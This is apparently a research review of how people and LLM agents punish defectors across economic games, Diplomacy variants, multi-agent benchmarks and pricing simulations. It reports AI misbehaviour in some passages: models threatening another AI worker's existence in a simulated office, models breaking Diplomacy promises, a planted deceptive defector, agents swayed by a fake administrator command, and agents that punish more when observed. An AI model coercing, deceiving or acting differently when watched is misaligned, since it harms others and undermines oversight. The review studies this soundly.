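Without punishment, people usually contribute about half their tokens in the first round and less as the game goes on. Fehr and Gächter (2000) found in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that contributions rose when people could pay to punish one another. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), they reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. People still paid to punish, mostly those who had contributed less than average, although they could never benefit if the person they punished contributed more later.

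In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let people choose in each round between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions. By the end, about 93% had chosen the group with sanctions, where contributions averaged 18.3 of 20 tokens.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 16 groups of participants around the world. Participants in some places punished almost only low contributors, while those in others punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment could be strong enough to cancel the benefit of having sanctions. One explanation is that free riders who have been punished take revenge on the cooperators they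 blame for it.

Testers can compare language models with these results, but there is no single human baseline. Whether an agent that punishes cooperators looks abnormal would depend on which city's participants it is compared with.

### Language models that choose their group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their seven-player game, described earlier, on the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. All seven agents in a game ran on the same model, and in every one of the 15 rounds each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. The table shows some of the results.

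| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

Llama-3.3-70B's agents contributed about as much as people did, while more than two thirds of o1-mini's contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. Models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less than the others. One o1-mini agent explained that the group it had joined had no way to enforce cooperation, so it would earn the most by contributing nothing. That is correct for a single round, but groups whose agents reason this way end up earning less.

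People used 1.66 punishments for every reward, and the models used between 0.00 and 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models strongly preferred rewards, and question whether the models understand deterrence. The highest ratio, 0.88, comes from a single run of o3-mini with high reasoning effort, so it is less reliable than the others.

The ratio also doesn't show how much the agents punished. Average payoffs can give a rough estimate, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment token destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Had Llama-3.3-70B's agents never punished, their contributions would have earned them about 51.2 tokens a round. They earned 46.8, which implies about 1.1 punishment tokens per agent per round. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for o3-mini with medium reasoning. Llama's agents seem to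 have punished about as much as o3-mini's but given far more rewards, which would explain why the two models' ratios differ by a factor of 12.

Rewards can also sustain cooperation, since an agent that stops contributing may stop receiving them. But agents have to keep paying rewards while everyone cooperates, whereas with a believable threat of punishment they pay nothing until someone free rides.

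The agents' labels also changed every round, which made it difficult to retaliate for earlier rounds. An agent couldn't follow a free rider from one round to the next or identify who had punished it. The contrast between reasoning models and the rest is from early 2025, and developers have since replaced all of the models with more capable ones.

### Later tests with open-weight models

Two experiments from 2026 nearly replicate this one. Both use the four-player game, give agents no choice of group, and test models small enough to run on a researcher's own hardware.

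Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a ten-round game, each agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the agent punished. In Teo's human comparison data, the option to punish raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but it slightly lowered contributions in all six models.

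| Model size | Change in final contribution | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| 32B | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

The targeting slope measures how much more punishment an agent receives for each additional token it contributes. A positive slope means the group punishes its most generous members, and a negative slope means it punishes free riders. Contributing one more token costs an agent 0.6 tokens, and each punishment point it receives costs 3 tokens, so punishment makes contributing worthwhile only if the slope, in punishment points, is below −0.2.

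By this standard, only the 32B model punished in a way that could deter free riding, and it barely did so. In that group, each extra token an agent contributed reduced its losses from punishment by about 0.75 tokens. In the 1.5B group, each extra token contributed increased those losses by about 1.9 tokens, on top of the 0.6 the agent gave up by contributing.

The retaliation correlation compares the punishment an agent receives in one round with the punishment it gives in the next. It is close to zero for every model size, so revenge doesn't appear to explain why some models punished high contributors. Teo also points out that the antisocial pattern was already present in round 1, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. This holds for the 1.5B and 14B models, but the 7B model punished low contributors at first and high contributors only later.

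The agents may not have known that they had been punished. In the prompts that Teo prints, the history lists everyone's contributions and the agent's own earnings but doesn't mention punishment. The prompts also state that targets won't learn who punished them. If the agents saw nothing else, they had little chance to retaliate and little reason to contribute more to avoid punishment. The result would then be weak evidence that punishment doesn't deter these models.

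Another limitation is that the software recorded a punishment of zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer. Teo argues that this has little effect on the slopes and correlations. But if the unreadable answers occur at random, they bias both measures toward zero, so some retaliation could go undetected. The slopes also changed substantially when Teo called the sanction a "fee" or "points" instead. With "fee", the 7B model contributed 16.0 tokens in the final round, slightly more than the 15.6 it contributed without sanctions.

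The second experiment covers more model families. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in several games, including public goods games with and without punishment. He could compare the two versions for nine models. In four of those, the option to punish significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most among the models that spent the most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

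Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. That may be true, but the agents' contributions also had less room to rise. Without punishment, eight of 11 models still contributed at least 78% of their tokens in the last round, compared with about 15% for people. When almost everyone contributes, punishment can do little good, and any punishment is likely to fall on cooperators. Bin Tareaf reports how much the agents punished but not whom, so his data can't settle whether they really respond in the opposite way.

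*Bias Cascade* (2026) describes at least one counterexample, a run in which agents punished early and contributions rose and stayed higher without further punishment. This is how deterrence should work, but a single run doesn't show how often it happens. Bin Tareaf cautions that his results don't establish how frontier models behave, and the same is true of Teo's.

### Messages and revenge

Agents can retaliate more easily when they know who punished them. In *PGG-Bench*, the developer Lech Mazur put 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 into five-player games with public messages. Every player started with 20 tokens and could spend up to 10 per round to punish one other player, who usually lost three times the amount spent.

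Gemini 2.0 Flash spent about 20% of its tokens on punishment, compared with about 1% for several other models, and came last in the overall ranking. The benchmark also records how often a model punishes a player that punished it in the previous round. GPT-4.5 Preview and two versions of Claude Sonnet had particularly high rates, so at least some models retaliate when they can identify the punisher.

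Agents also punished for reasons other than free riding. They had instructions to finish with more tokens than the others, and paying 1 token to take 3 from the leader brings an agent 2 tokens closer to first place. Some agents openly proposed attacking the richest player, while others said they wanted justice. One Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent said it would spend $10 punishing a defector in the final round, after noting there was "no future benefit" in contributing. Punishment in the last round can't deter later defection, but the instruction to beat the others might explain it.

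Without public messages, the agents contributed less, punished more than twice as much, and typically finished with 4 to 12 tokens. If nobody had contributed or punished, each would have kept the original 20.

Messages don't always raise payoffs, though. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) let four agents send one-word messages in a ten-round game with punishment. With a pool multiplier of 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but reduced the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens between players, so punishment must have caused the fall in the average payoff. With a multiplier of 4, every agent that could send messages contributed fully, and the average payoff rose from 457.9 to 480.0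 tokens.

Sanctions can increase cooperation and still leave a group worse off if punishment costs more than the extra cooperation earns. A tester who looked only at contributions would have called both experiments a success.

### Rejecting unfair offers

The ultimatum game gives a simpler measure of costly punishment. A responder who rejects a low offer gives up its own share to deprive the proposer of a larger one. If the proposer offers an 80:20 split of €40, rejecting it costs the responder €8 and the proposer €32.

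In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) made this offer to 17 open-weight models. The models accepted it 80.4% of the time, compared with 81.0% for people. But the averages match partly by coincidence, because the models' average combines very different behavior. Five models always accepted, while one accepted only about 20% of the time, and most of the agents had instructions to play a personality somewhere between very fair and ruthless.

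A single rejection rate also can't show whether an agent punishes unfairness or rejects everything. Bin Tareaf therefore presented each model with offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. Two models, Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma-2, rejected nearly all of them, including even splits, so their behavior can't be a response to unfairness.

Bin Tareaf then changed the game so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. A player who only wants points should now refuse anything below 40. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason, used that cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even those of 10 points. Qwen3-32B began rejecting offers up to 30 points, close to the level at which people often refuse in the ordinary game. It may have been reproducing a familiar result from its training data without calculating the payoff from rejection.

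Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, measured the smallest share that each model would accept. It was about 10% for GPT-4o, 7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Results for humans vary at least as much. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites one experiment with an average threshold of about 33% and another in which 81% of participants accepted splits as unequal as 85:15.

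*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models rejected unfair offers more often after a prompt designed to induce sadness or disgust. People do the same in some experiments, and the paper notes that the models may have learned this pattern from published descriptions of those experiments.

### Punishment by bystanders

In what psychologists call third-party punishment, a bystander punishes a player for cheating someone else, so self-protection can't be the reason. If the players are anonymous and meet only once, the bystander also can't expect better treatment in return.

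Li and Shirado compared models in both roles, running 100 one-round games for each. The table shows how many times each model paid to punish.

| Model | As the victim | As a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 100 |

GPT-4o nearly always punished on someone else's behalf but rarely on its own behalf. An agent like this could help protect others from exploitation while remaining easy to exploit itself, and a tester who measured only one role would miss that. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in both roles. The DeepSeek and Claude models showed no such consistent pattern, so reasoning doesn't always make a model less punitive.

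Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, examined how bystanders respond to the size of the offense and the price of punishment. One player divided 30 points with another, and an observer with 10 points could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The researchers compared about 4,000 agents, running on four models, with just over 1,000 people.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often overall. Their punishment rate jumped when the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then rose little as the split became more unequal. Price also affected the models less, although the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were closer to people in this respect. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, which suggests that it did not process the trade-off correctly.

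Observers could not choose a milder penalty, so one who objected to a 16:14 split had to take all 16 points from the divider or do nothing. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models would have matched the size of the penalty to the unfairness of the split. The researchers also found that asking agents to rate their emotions before deciding made them punish more, and the main experiment included that question. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used the same kind of game with five models and describes several of them as roughly similar to people.

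Punishing can also earn an agent trust, and this private benefit would partly solve the second-order problem. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) tested this with simulated agents. When others could see their decision, 64.8% of the agents punished a selfish player, compared with 48.9% when the decision was private. Agents that had to decide whom to trust also sent more money to punishers. The researchers had first checked their agents against human behavior in a similar experiment, so reputation may affect other LLM agents less. Still, an agent that punishes during a public test may do so less in private.

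### Managers that threaten subordinates

Agents in real workplaces are more likely to threaten each other than to buy punishment points. In 2026, researchers tested this by placing a model in a simulated office where it needed another AI worker, Atlas, to do a simple task such as tidying a spreadsheet. Atlas always politely refused. The model could send another message, report failure, or claim the task was complete. The researchers scored each conversation on a nine-step scale, from an ordinary request to a threat to Atlas's existence.

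Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, although they were not instructed to apply pressure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so at most once in 60 conversations.

In these conversations, the model was a coordinator with no stated authority, and it could see the nine-step scale, which may have given it the idea of making a threat. When the researchers hid the scale, the four models that had made threats still made them in 109 of 240 conversations. When the researchers also described the model as Atlas's manager, the number rose to 166 of 240.

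When Atlas had a good excuse for refusing, such as a scheduling conflict, Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened it every time, while Grok and GPT-5.2 became somewhat milder. An explicit instruction not to coerce stopped the threats entirely.

This scenario tests willingness to threaten, which is different from willingness to pay to punish. The model only had to send another message to make a threat, and the researchers gave it no chance to carry one out. A model that readily makes threats might never act on them, and another might impose penalties without warning. The scenario also seems to have specified that Atlas would be decommissioned if it failed, so some of the threats may have repeated what the model had been told.

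### What to record

A tester can measure more directly how readily an agent punishes by placing it among three scripted players in the four-player game. In the invented example below, players A and B always contribute 20 tokens. Player C does too, except in rounds 3 and 4, when it contributes nothing. The agent pays 1 token to take 3 from its target.

| Round | C's contribution | Tokens spent punishing C | Tokens spent punishing A and B |
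|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows whom the agent punishes other than the free rider. The prompt should leave this choice open. The prompt in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) invites agents to sanction players "who over-extracted" from a shared resource, so it would be a poor test of whom they would choose to punish.

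How much punishment is enough depends on what the free rider gained. Here, C gains 12 tokens in each round of free riding and loses 15 to punishment, so free riding leaves it 3 tokens worse off. If the agent had spent 3 tokens a round, C would have kept a profit of 3 tokens. If the agent had spent 10, C would have lost 30 tokens, much more than deterrence requires.

The tester can measure how much the agent will spend to punish C by repeating the game with each token removing 1 or 2 tokens from C instead of 3. Moving the free riding to a known last round also helps, because punishing can no longer earn the agent anything then. Another version should include another agent that is willing to punish C, to see whether the agent being tested leaves the punishing to others.

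The agent in the example stops punishing one round late, spending 2 more tokens on C after C has started contributing again. Such a short delay does little harm. But an agent that keeps punishing through round 10 gives C no reason to cooperate again, and if C were another LLM agent able to retaliate, the two could keep punishing each other.

Scripted players ignore punishment, so they can't show whether it improves behavior. Testing that requires a group of real agents who know when they have been punished and why. The tester can cancel half of the punishments at random before they reach their targets, then compare how much the punished targets and the other targets contribute in later rounds. The difference is the effect of being punished. This is better than comparing punished agents with agents nobody tried to punish, since the punished ones were probably contributing less to begin with.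 The tester should also subtract what the group spent and lost on punishment from what it gained in contributions.

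## Diplomacy and other complex simulations

In most of the games described so far, an agent can punish a defector with a single move, such as defecting in return or spending a token. Retaliation in the real world usually takes more work. A firm that wants to drop a dishonest supplier may first need to find another one, and the supplier may not care until several customers leave together. Complex simulations add some of these difficulties. They involve more agents, who talk to each other, and an agent that wants to punish a defector has to plan how and often needs help.

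### Welfare Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power in the early 20th century. They compete for 34 supply centers, and the first player to hold 18 wins. Players exchange private messages, then give orders to their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once. To force its way into an occupied province, a unit needs support from another unit, which may belong to another player.

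Only one player can win, so cooperation rarely lasts. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues changed three rules to create Welfare Diplomacy:

- After each winter, a player receives welfare points equal to the number of centers it holds minus the number of units it has.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years, whoever is ahead.
- Each player tries to collect as many welfare points as possible, and nobody wins or loses.

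Players can also keep fewer units than they have centers. A player with five centers and five units earns nothing, while one that disbands all five units earns five points a year but can't defend itself. Everyone can therefore gain by disarming together, but each player is then tempted to rearm and take its neighbors' empty centers.

### Why early disarmament depends on punishment

Mukobi and colleagues analyzed this problem on a simplified map, where each player starts with one home center and can take one neutral center next to it. All the neutral centers border each other. The players take their neutral centers in the first year, then wait until an agreed year *k* to disband all their units. If the game lasts *T* years, each player earns 2*T* − *k* + 1 points. In a ten-year game, each player earns 20 points if they all disband in the first year and 11 if they wait until the last year.

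Waiting until the last year to disarm is easy to enforce. Until then everyone is armed, so no player can take another's occupied center alone. If a player disarms early to gain an advantage, two others can take its empty centers.

Disarming in the first year is much harder to enforce. Suppose one player keeps its unit and builds a second while the others disband. It earns 0 points that year instead of 2. The next year it seizes two undefended centers, disbands both units and earns 4 points, which makes up the loss. If nobody responds, it earns 4 points a year from then on, twice what it would have earned by keeping the agreement.

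The others can stop this by rebuilding at least four units between them and retaking the centers. For games with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues proved that a coordinated response can always leave the attacker no better off by the end, except when the players disarm two years before the end. Some responses are intricate. For instance, the punishers may order two units into the same empty province so that neither gets in and a defeated attacker can't retreat there.

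Punishing also lowers the punisher's own score by a point a year for each unit rebuilt. Mukobi and colleagues note that players may score higher by not punishing, so the equilibrium isn't necessarily subgame-perfect. This resembles the second-order free-rider problem in public goods games, except that the punishers also have to agree on a plan.

### Exploitation by coalitions

In a seven-player game, several players can exploit the others at once. Mukobi and colleagues therefore defined exploitability for coalitions:

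$$E(\pi,\mathcal{C})=\max_{C\in\mathcal{C}}\ \min_{i\in C}\left[u_i\big(\pi_{N\setminus C},\,\pi^{\text{Exp}}_{C}\big)-u_i(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the tested agents' usual strategies, $N$ for all seven players and $\mathcal{C}$ for the list of coalitions the researchers tried. The first $u_i$ is what member $i$ earns when its coalition $C$ exploits the rest, who play as usual. The second is what the same country earns on average when nobody exploits, so the difference is that member's gain. The minimum is the smallest gain in the coalition, used because a coalition is attractive to all its members only if each of them profits. The maximum then selects the coalition whose smallest gain is largest.

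Mukobi and colleagues built a single exploiter by combining two existing players, rather than searching for each coalition's best response. They didn't train it against the agents it faced. It starts by playing peacefully, as GPT-4 would. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, it switches to a program trained to conquer territory in ordinary Diplomacy. When an exploiter has more than ten centers, or two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points.

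The researchers tested five countries as lone exploiters and five pairs of countries that don't border each other. One exploiter was enough to gain at the others' expense. Adding a second lowered the score, even though the two conquered more of the map.

For example, suppose England gains 30 points by exploiting alone. If Turkey joins in, England gains 25 and Turkey gains 12. The exploiters' total gain rises from 30 to 37, but the score drops from 30 to 12 because it includes only Turkey's gain.

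The score therefore measures how tempting it is for every member to join, not how much damage the coalition does. A lower score for pairs doesn't mean that the agents resist pairs better. The score may also understate the temptation to join, because it compares Turkey's result with a peaceful game. If England is going to attack anyway, Turkey may lose centers of its own by not joining. A tester should also report the coalition's total gain and the victims' losses.

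### Agents that trusted their attackers

Of the six language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested, only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players that moved at random in ordinary games against copies of themselves. GPT-4's agents took neutral centers, signed non-aggression pacts and steadily disarmed. In the five games the researchers examined closely, none of these agents rearmed after disbanding units.

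They behaved much the same way when an exploiter attacked. In one game, Germany captured an English home center, and England, which had no units left, still credited Germany with "upholding non-aggression pacts". Austria noticed the aggression and said it was worried, but disbanded its only unit anyway. In another game, Russia captured every Turkish center, and Turkey remained optimistic about everyone's commitment to peace. The agents also made little effort to organize the joint defense that the proof requires.

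This is good evidence that those GPT-4 agents were exploitable, but the scores are imprecise. The researchers ran only five games per condition because most games used more than three million prompt tokens. They ran each exploitation test once, and the score is the best result from five coalitions, so one lucky game can raise it.

Comparing models is harder still because the exploiter used GPT-4 for its peaceful phases even when the other players were weaker models. Its baseline was what those weaker models earned when playing each other, so some of its apparent gain may come from GPT-4 being a better player.

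GPT-4 was less peaceful in ordinary Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. In the ordinary game, its agents considered surprise attacks and described invasions as defensive. Its trusting play in Welfare Diplomacy must therefore have depended partly on the rules and instructions.

### Later Diplomacy tests

In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models in the standard game. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. The researchers also used GPT-4o to judge how often four of the models broke their promises, over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

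These rates may overstate how often the models betrayed other players, because the judge also counted failures to act as broken promises, and the game rejected 6 to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models broke 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, compared with 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most limit their freedom. Another explanation is that support is harder than neutrality, since a support order must match another unit's move exactly, while a neutral player only has to stay away. The researchers found that models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong.

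Players need support to dislodge an attacker, so an agent that can't coordinate support will struggle to punish an attack even if it tries. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) suggests that many models lacked even simpler skills. Only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version of Diplomacy, and o1-mini couldn't attack other powers' units to gain centers. Mukobi and colleagues had reported high basic proficiency for most of their models. But their measure covered only readable output, legal orders and the share of centers that someone owned, so an agent could score well without being able to defend a center.

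Passive play can also come from the prompt. Mistral Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time with an early prompt, and 24.1% after Duffy and colleagues rewrote it to encourage attacks. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France instead of three.

In a separate experiment, a player whom everyone considered an enemy tried to win over opponents run by Mistral Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator command worked about as often as the best of these methods but changed the opponents' attitudes more than twice as much. Such gullibility could undermine deterrence, since an attacker might persuade others not to punish it.

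*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used four-year games of Welfare Diplomacy to study translation, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared how people and models negotiate. Neither updates the exploitability scores from 2023, which provide little information about current models.

### Melting Pot: scoring agents among strangers

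An agent may do well with partners it knows and fail with anyone else. DeepMind's Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), tests for this with agents trained by reinforcement learning in small grid worlds. Developers can train their agents in an environment for as long as they like, but the agents don't meet the "background" players until the test. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, excluding the background players.

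In resident mode, the tested agents outnumber the strangers, which shows whether a few outsiders can disrupt a cooperative group. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and the tested agents have to adapt to their habits. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 environments and 250 test scenarios.

Several scenarios are based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In one, the partner defects until punished, then switches to tit for tat. An agent that always cooperates earns close to 0 points per encounter, one that never forgives earns about 1, and one that punishes and then resumes cooperation can earn nearly 3. Few other tests reward both retaliation and forgiveness in the same game.

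But the score can also reward exploitation. When the background players always cooperate, the tested agent earns the most by always defecting. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring what the background players earn, which would reveal the harm to them.

The published scores run from 0 to 1, but this scale can be misleading. Usually, 0 represents the performance of an agent that moves at random, and 1 that of an exploiter trained directly on the test scenario. In some scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent, which made the tested agents' scores look too high. In the Coins environment, the random agent did so badly that every tested agent seemed successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

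Even an obvious attack can be hard to interpret in these worlds. In one farming environment, an agent can hit another with a beam that freezes it for 25 steps, and the target loses 10 points if it is hit again soon afterward. An agent might use the beam to punish a free rider or to get a rival away from the berries.

### The Concordia contest

In 2024, 25 teams entered LLM agents in the Concordia contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The contest kept Melting Pot's unfamiliar partners and its resident and visitor modes but replaced the grid worlds with stories told in text. Agents say what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens. The five settings include haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages.

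Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the entries differed only in the code around it. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, and only five entries clearly beat the organizers' "rational agent". Entries did worse in scenarios that required them to discourage antisocial behavior, and the lowest-ranked agents were typically weak at this.

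This might mean that the agents were reluctant to punish, but Smith and colleagues inferred the skill from scores rather than counting punishments. Both settings that required agents to discourage antisocial behavior also required persuasion and calculation, which may be difficult for a small model. Several teams also reported much higher scores in the development scenarios than in the final ones, so some entries may have been overfitted to the development scenarios.

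### One planted defector

A tester can plant a misbehaving agent instead of waiting for one to appear. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this in GovSim, a simulation in which four agents share a resource such as a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The agents discuss how much to take, and the resource collapses if they take too much.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans for the planted agent, rejected any that broke the rules, chose the best and revised it after each round. The plans covered six behaviors: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to corner the resource, and panic buying. The table shows averages across all six.

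| Model | Rounds survived, no planted agent | Rounds survived, one planted agent | Units per agent, no planted agent | Units per agent, one planted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
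| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues conclude that cooperative agents keep the system perfectly stable and that one uncooperative agent can quickly destroy it. Perfect stability held only for the two GPT models. Mistral 7B's groups collapsed in the first round even without an uncooperative agent.

Defecting may not have benefited the planted agent, either. With GPT-4.1-mini, the four agents together collected about 191 units when one of them was planted. The average inequality between them implies that the richest agent took about 55% of the total, or 105 units, which is less than the 120 it would have had if everyone had cooperated. The same calculation gives about 99 units for GPT-5-mini. These figures are rough because they combine six behaviors, and some planted agents probably did profit. But they suggest that the groups were more vulnerable to sabotage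 than to profitable exploitation.

The experiment also shows how punishment can fail when everyone depends on the same resource. In one sample plan, the punishing agent takes at most 8 units a round and warns the others not to exceed that. When another agent takes 15, the punishing agent starts taking 40 a round and never stops. This version of grim trigger hurts the two innocent agents as much as the offender. The ordinary agents face a similar problem, because they can complain about an overfisher but can't fine it.

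*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports a similar test with newer models in a five-round prisoner's dilemma. Adding agents that tended to defect lowered the cooperation rate from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. These rates include the added agents' moves, so they don't measure how much the other agents retaliated.

### Poor tactics or a lenient disposition

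Even in a simple game, it can be unclear whether an agent missed a defection or chose to tolerate it. In a complex simulation, the agent may also have tried to respond and failed, so its losses are even harder to explain. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue for simpler games partly for this reason. Their benchmark has 24 games in four levels, from single choices to games with hidden roles. They tested 11 models and 50 people, with and without messages.

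Each player received separate scores for its actions, the reasons it gave and its messages. The table shows some average scores out of 100 on the hardest level.

| Player | Actions | Reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| People | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model trained for long reasoning, had the highest reasoning score of these players and by far the lowest message score. An agent like this might work out that an attacker needs punishing but fail to persuade anyone to help.

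The separate scores are useful, but they don't measure punishment directly. The action score can combine retaliation with payoffs and other measures, so a high score doesn't mean an agent retaliates more. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, judged the reasoning. Xie and colleagues report that their main conclusions held with a different judge, but acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

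Another approach is to start with a simple game and add one complication at a time. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) begins with a group game without communication, then adds speech, enforcement and managers. In the first version, Grok cooperated 16% of the time and Qwen 0%. Once they could talk, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, while Grok was rarely deceptive.

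In a game as complex as Diplomacy, a tester could replay the turn after a betrayal. Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns 30 to 120 times, using about one eightieth of the tokens that full games would need. The tester could run the same turn in three versions: unchanged, with a note stating who attacked, and with an instruction to retaliate. If the agent defends itself once it has the note, it had probably missed the attack. If it responds well only when instructed, it was probably being lenient. If it gives useless orders even with the instruction, the problem is tactical, and making the agent more willing to punish won't help much.

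## Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

Learned punishment is much easier to study in pricing than in Diplomacy, because a seller can punish a rival just by lowering its price, without allies or tactics. Two sellers of similar products both earn more if they keep prices high, but each can earn even more by undercutting the other. High prices therefore last only if a seller that undercuts expects retaliation, or if neither seller has discovered that undercutting is profitable. Economists call only the first case collusion, so they have spent years working out how to distinguish it from the second.

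### Sellers that learn by trial and error

In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two simulated firms set prices simultaneously in each round. Each firm has a unit cost of 1, and buyers buy one of the two products or nothing. The competitive price, at which neither firm can earn more in that round by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

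Per 100 potential buyers, each firm earns about 22.3 a round at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. If one firm cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 while the other keeps its price unchanged, the first earns about 41.2 and its rival's profit falls to 20.1. The game is therefore a social dilemma in which cutting the price is defection. Grim trigger would deter price cuts at discount factors of about 0.4 or higher, and the firms in the experiment had a discount factor of 0.95.

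Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table that estimates how much each price is worth after each pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such pairs, so the table has 3,375 entries. After every round the program updates one of them:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

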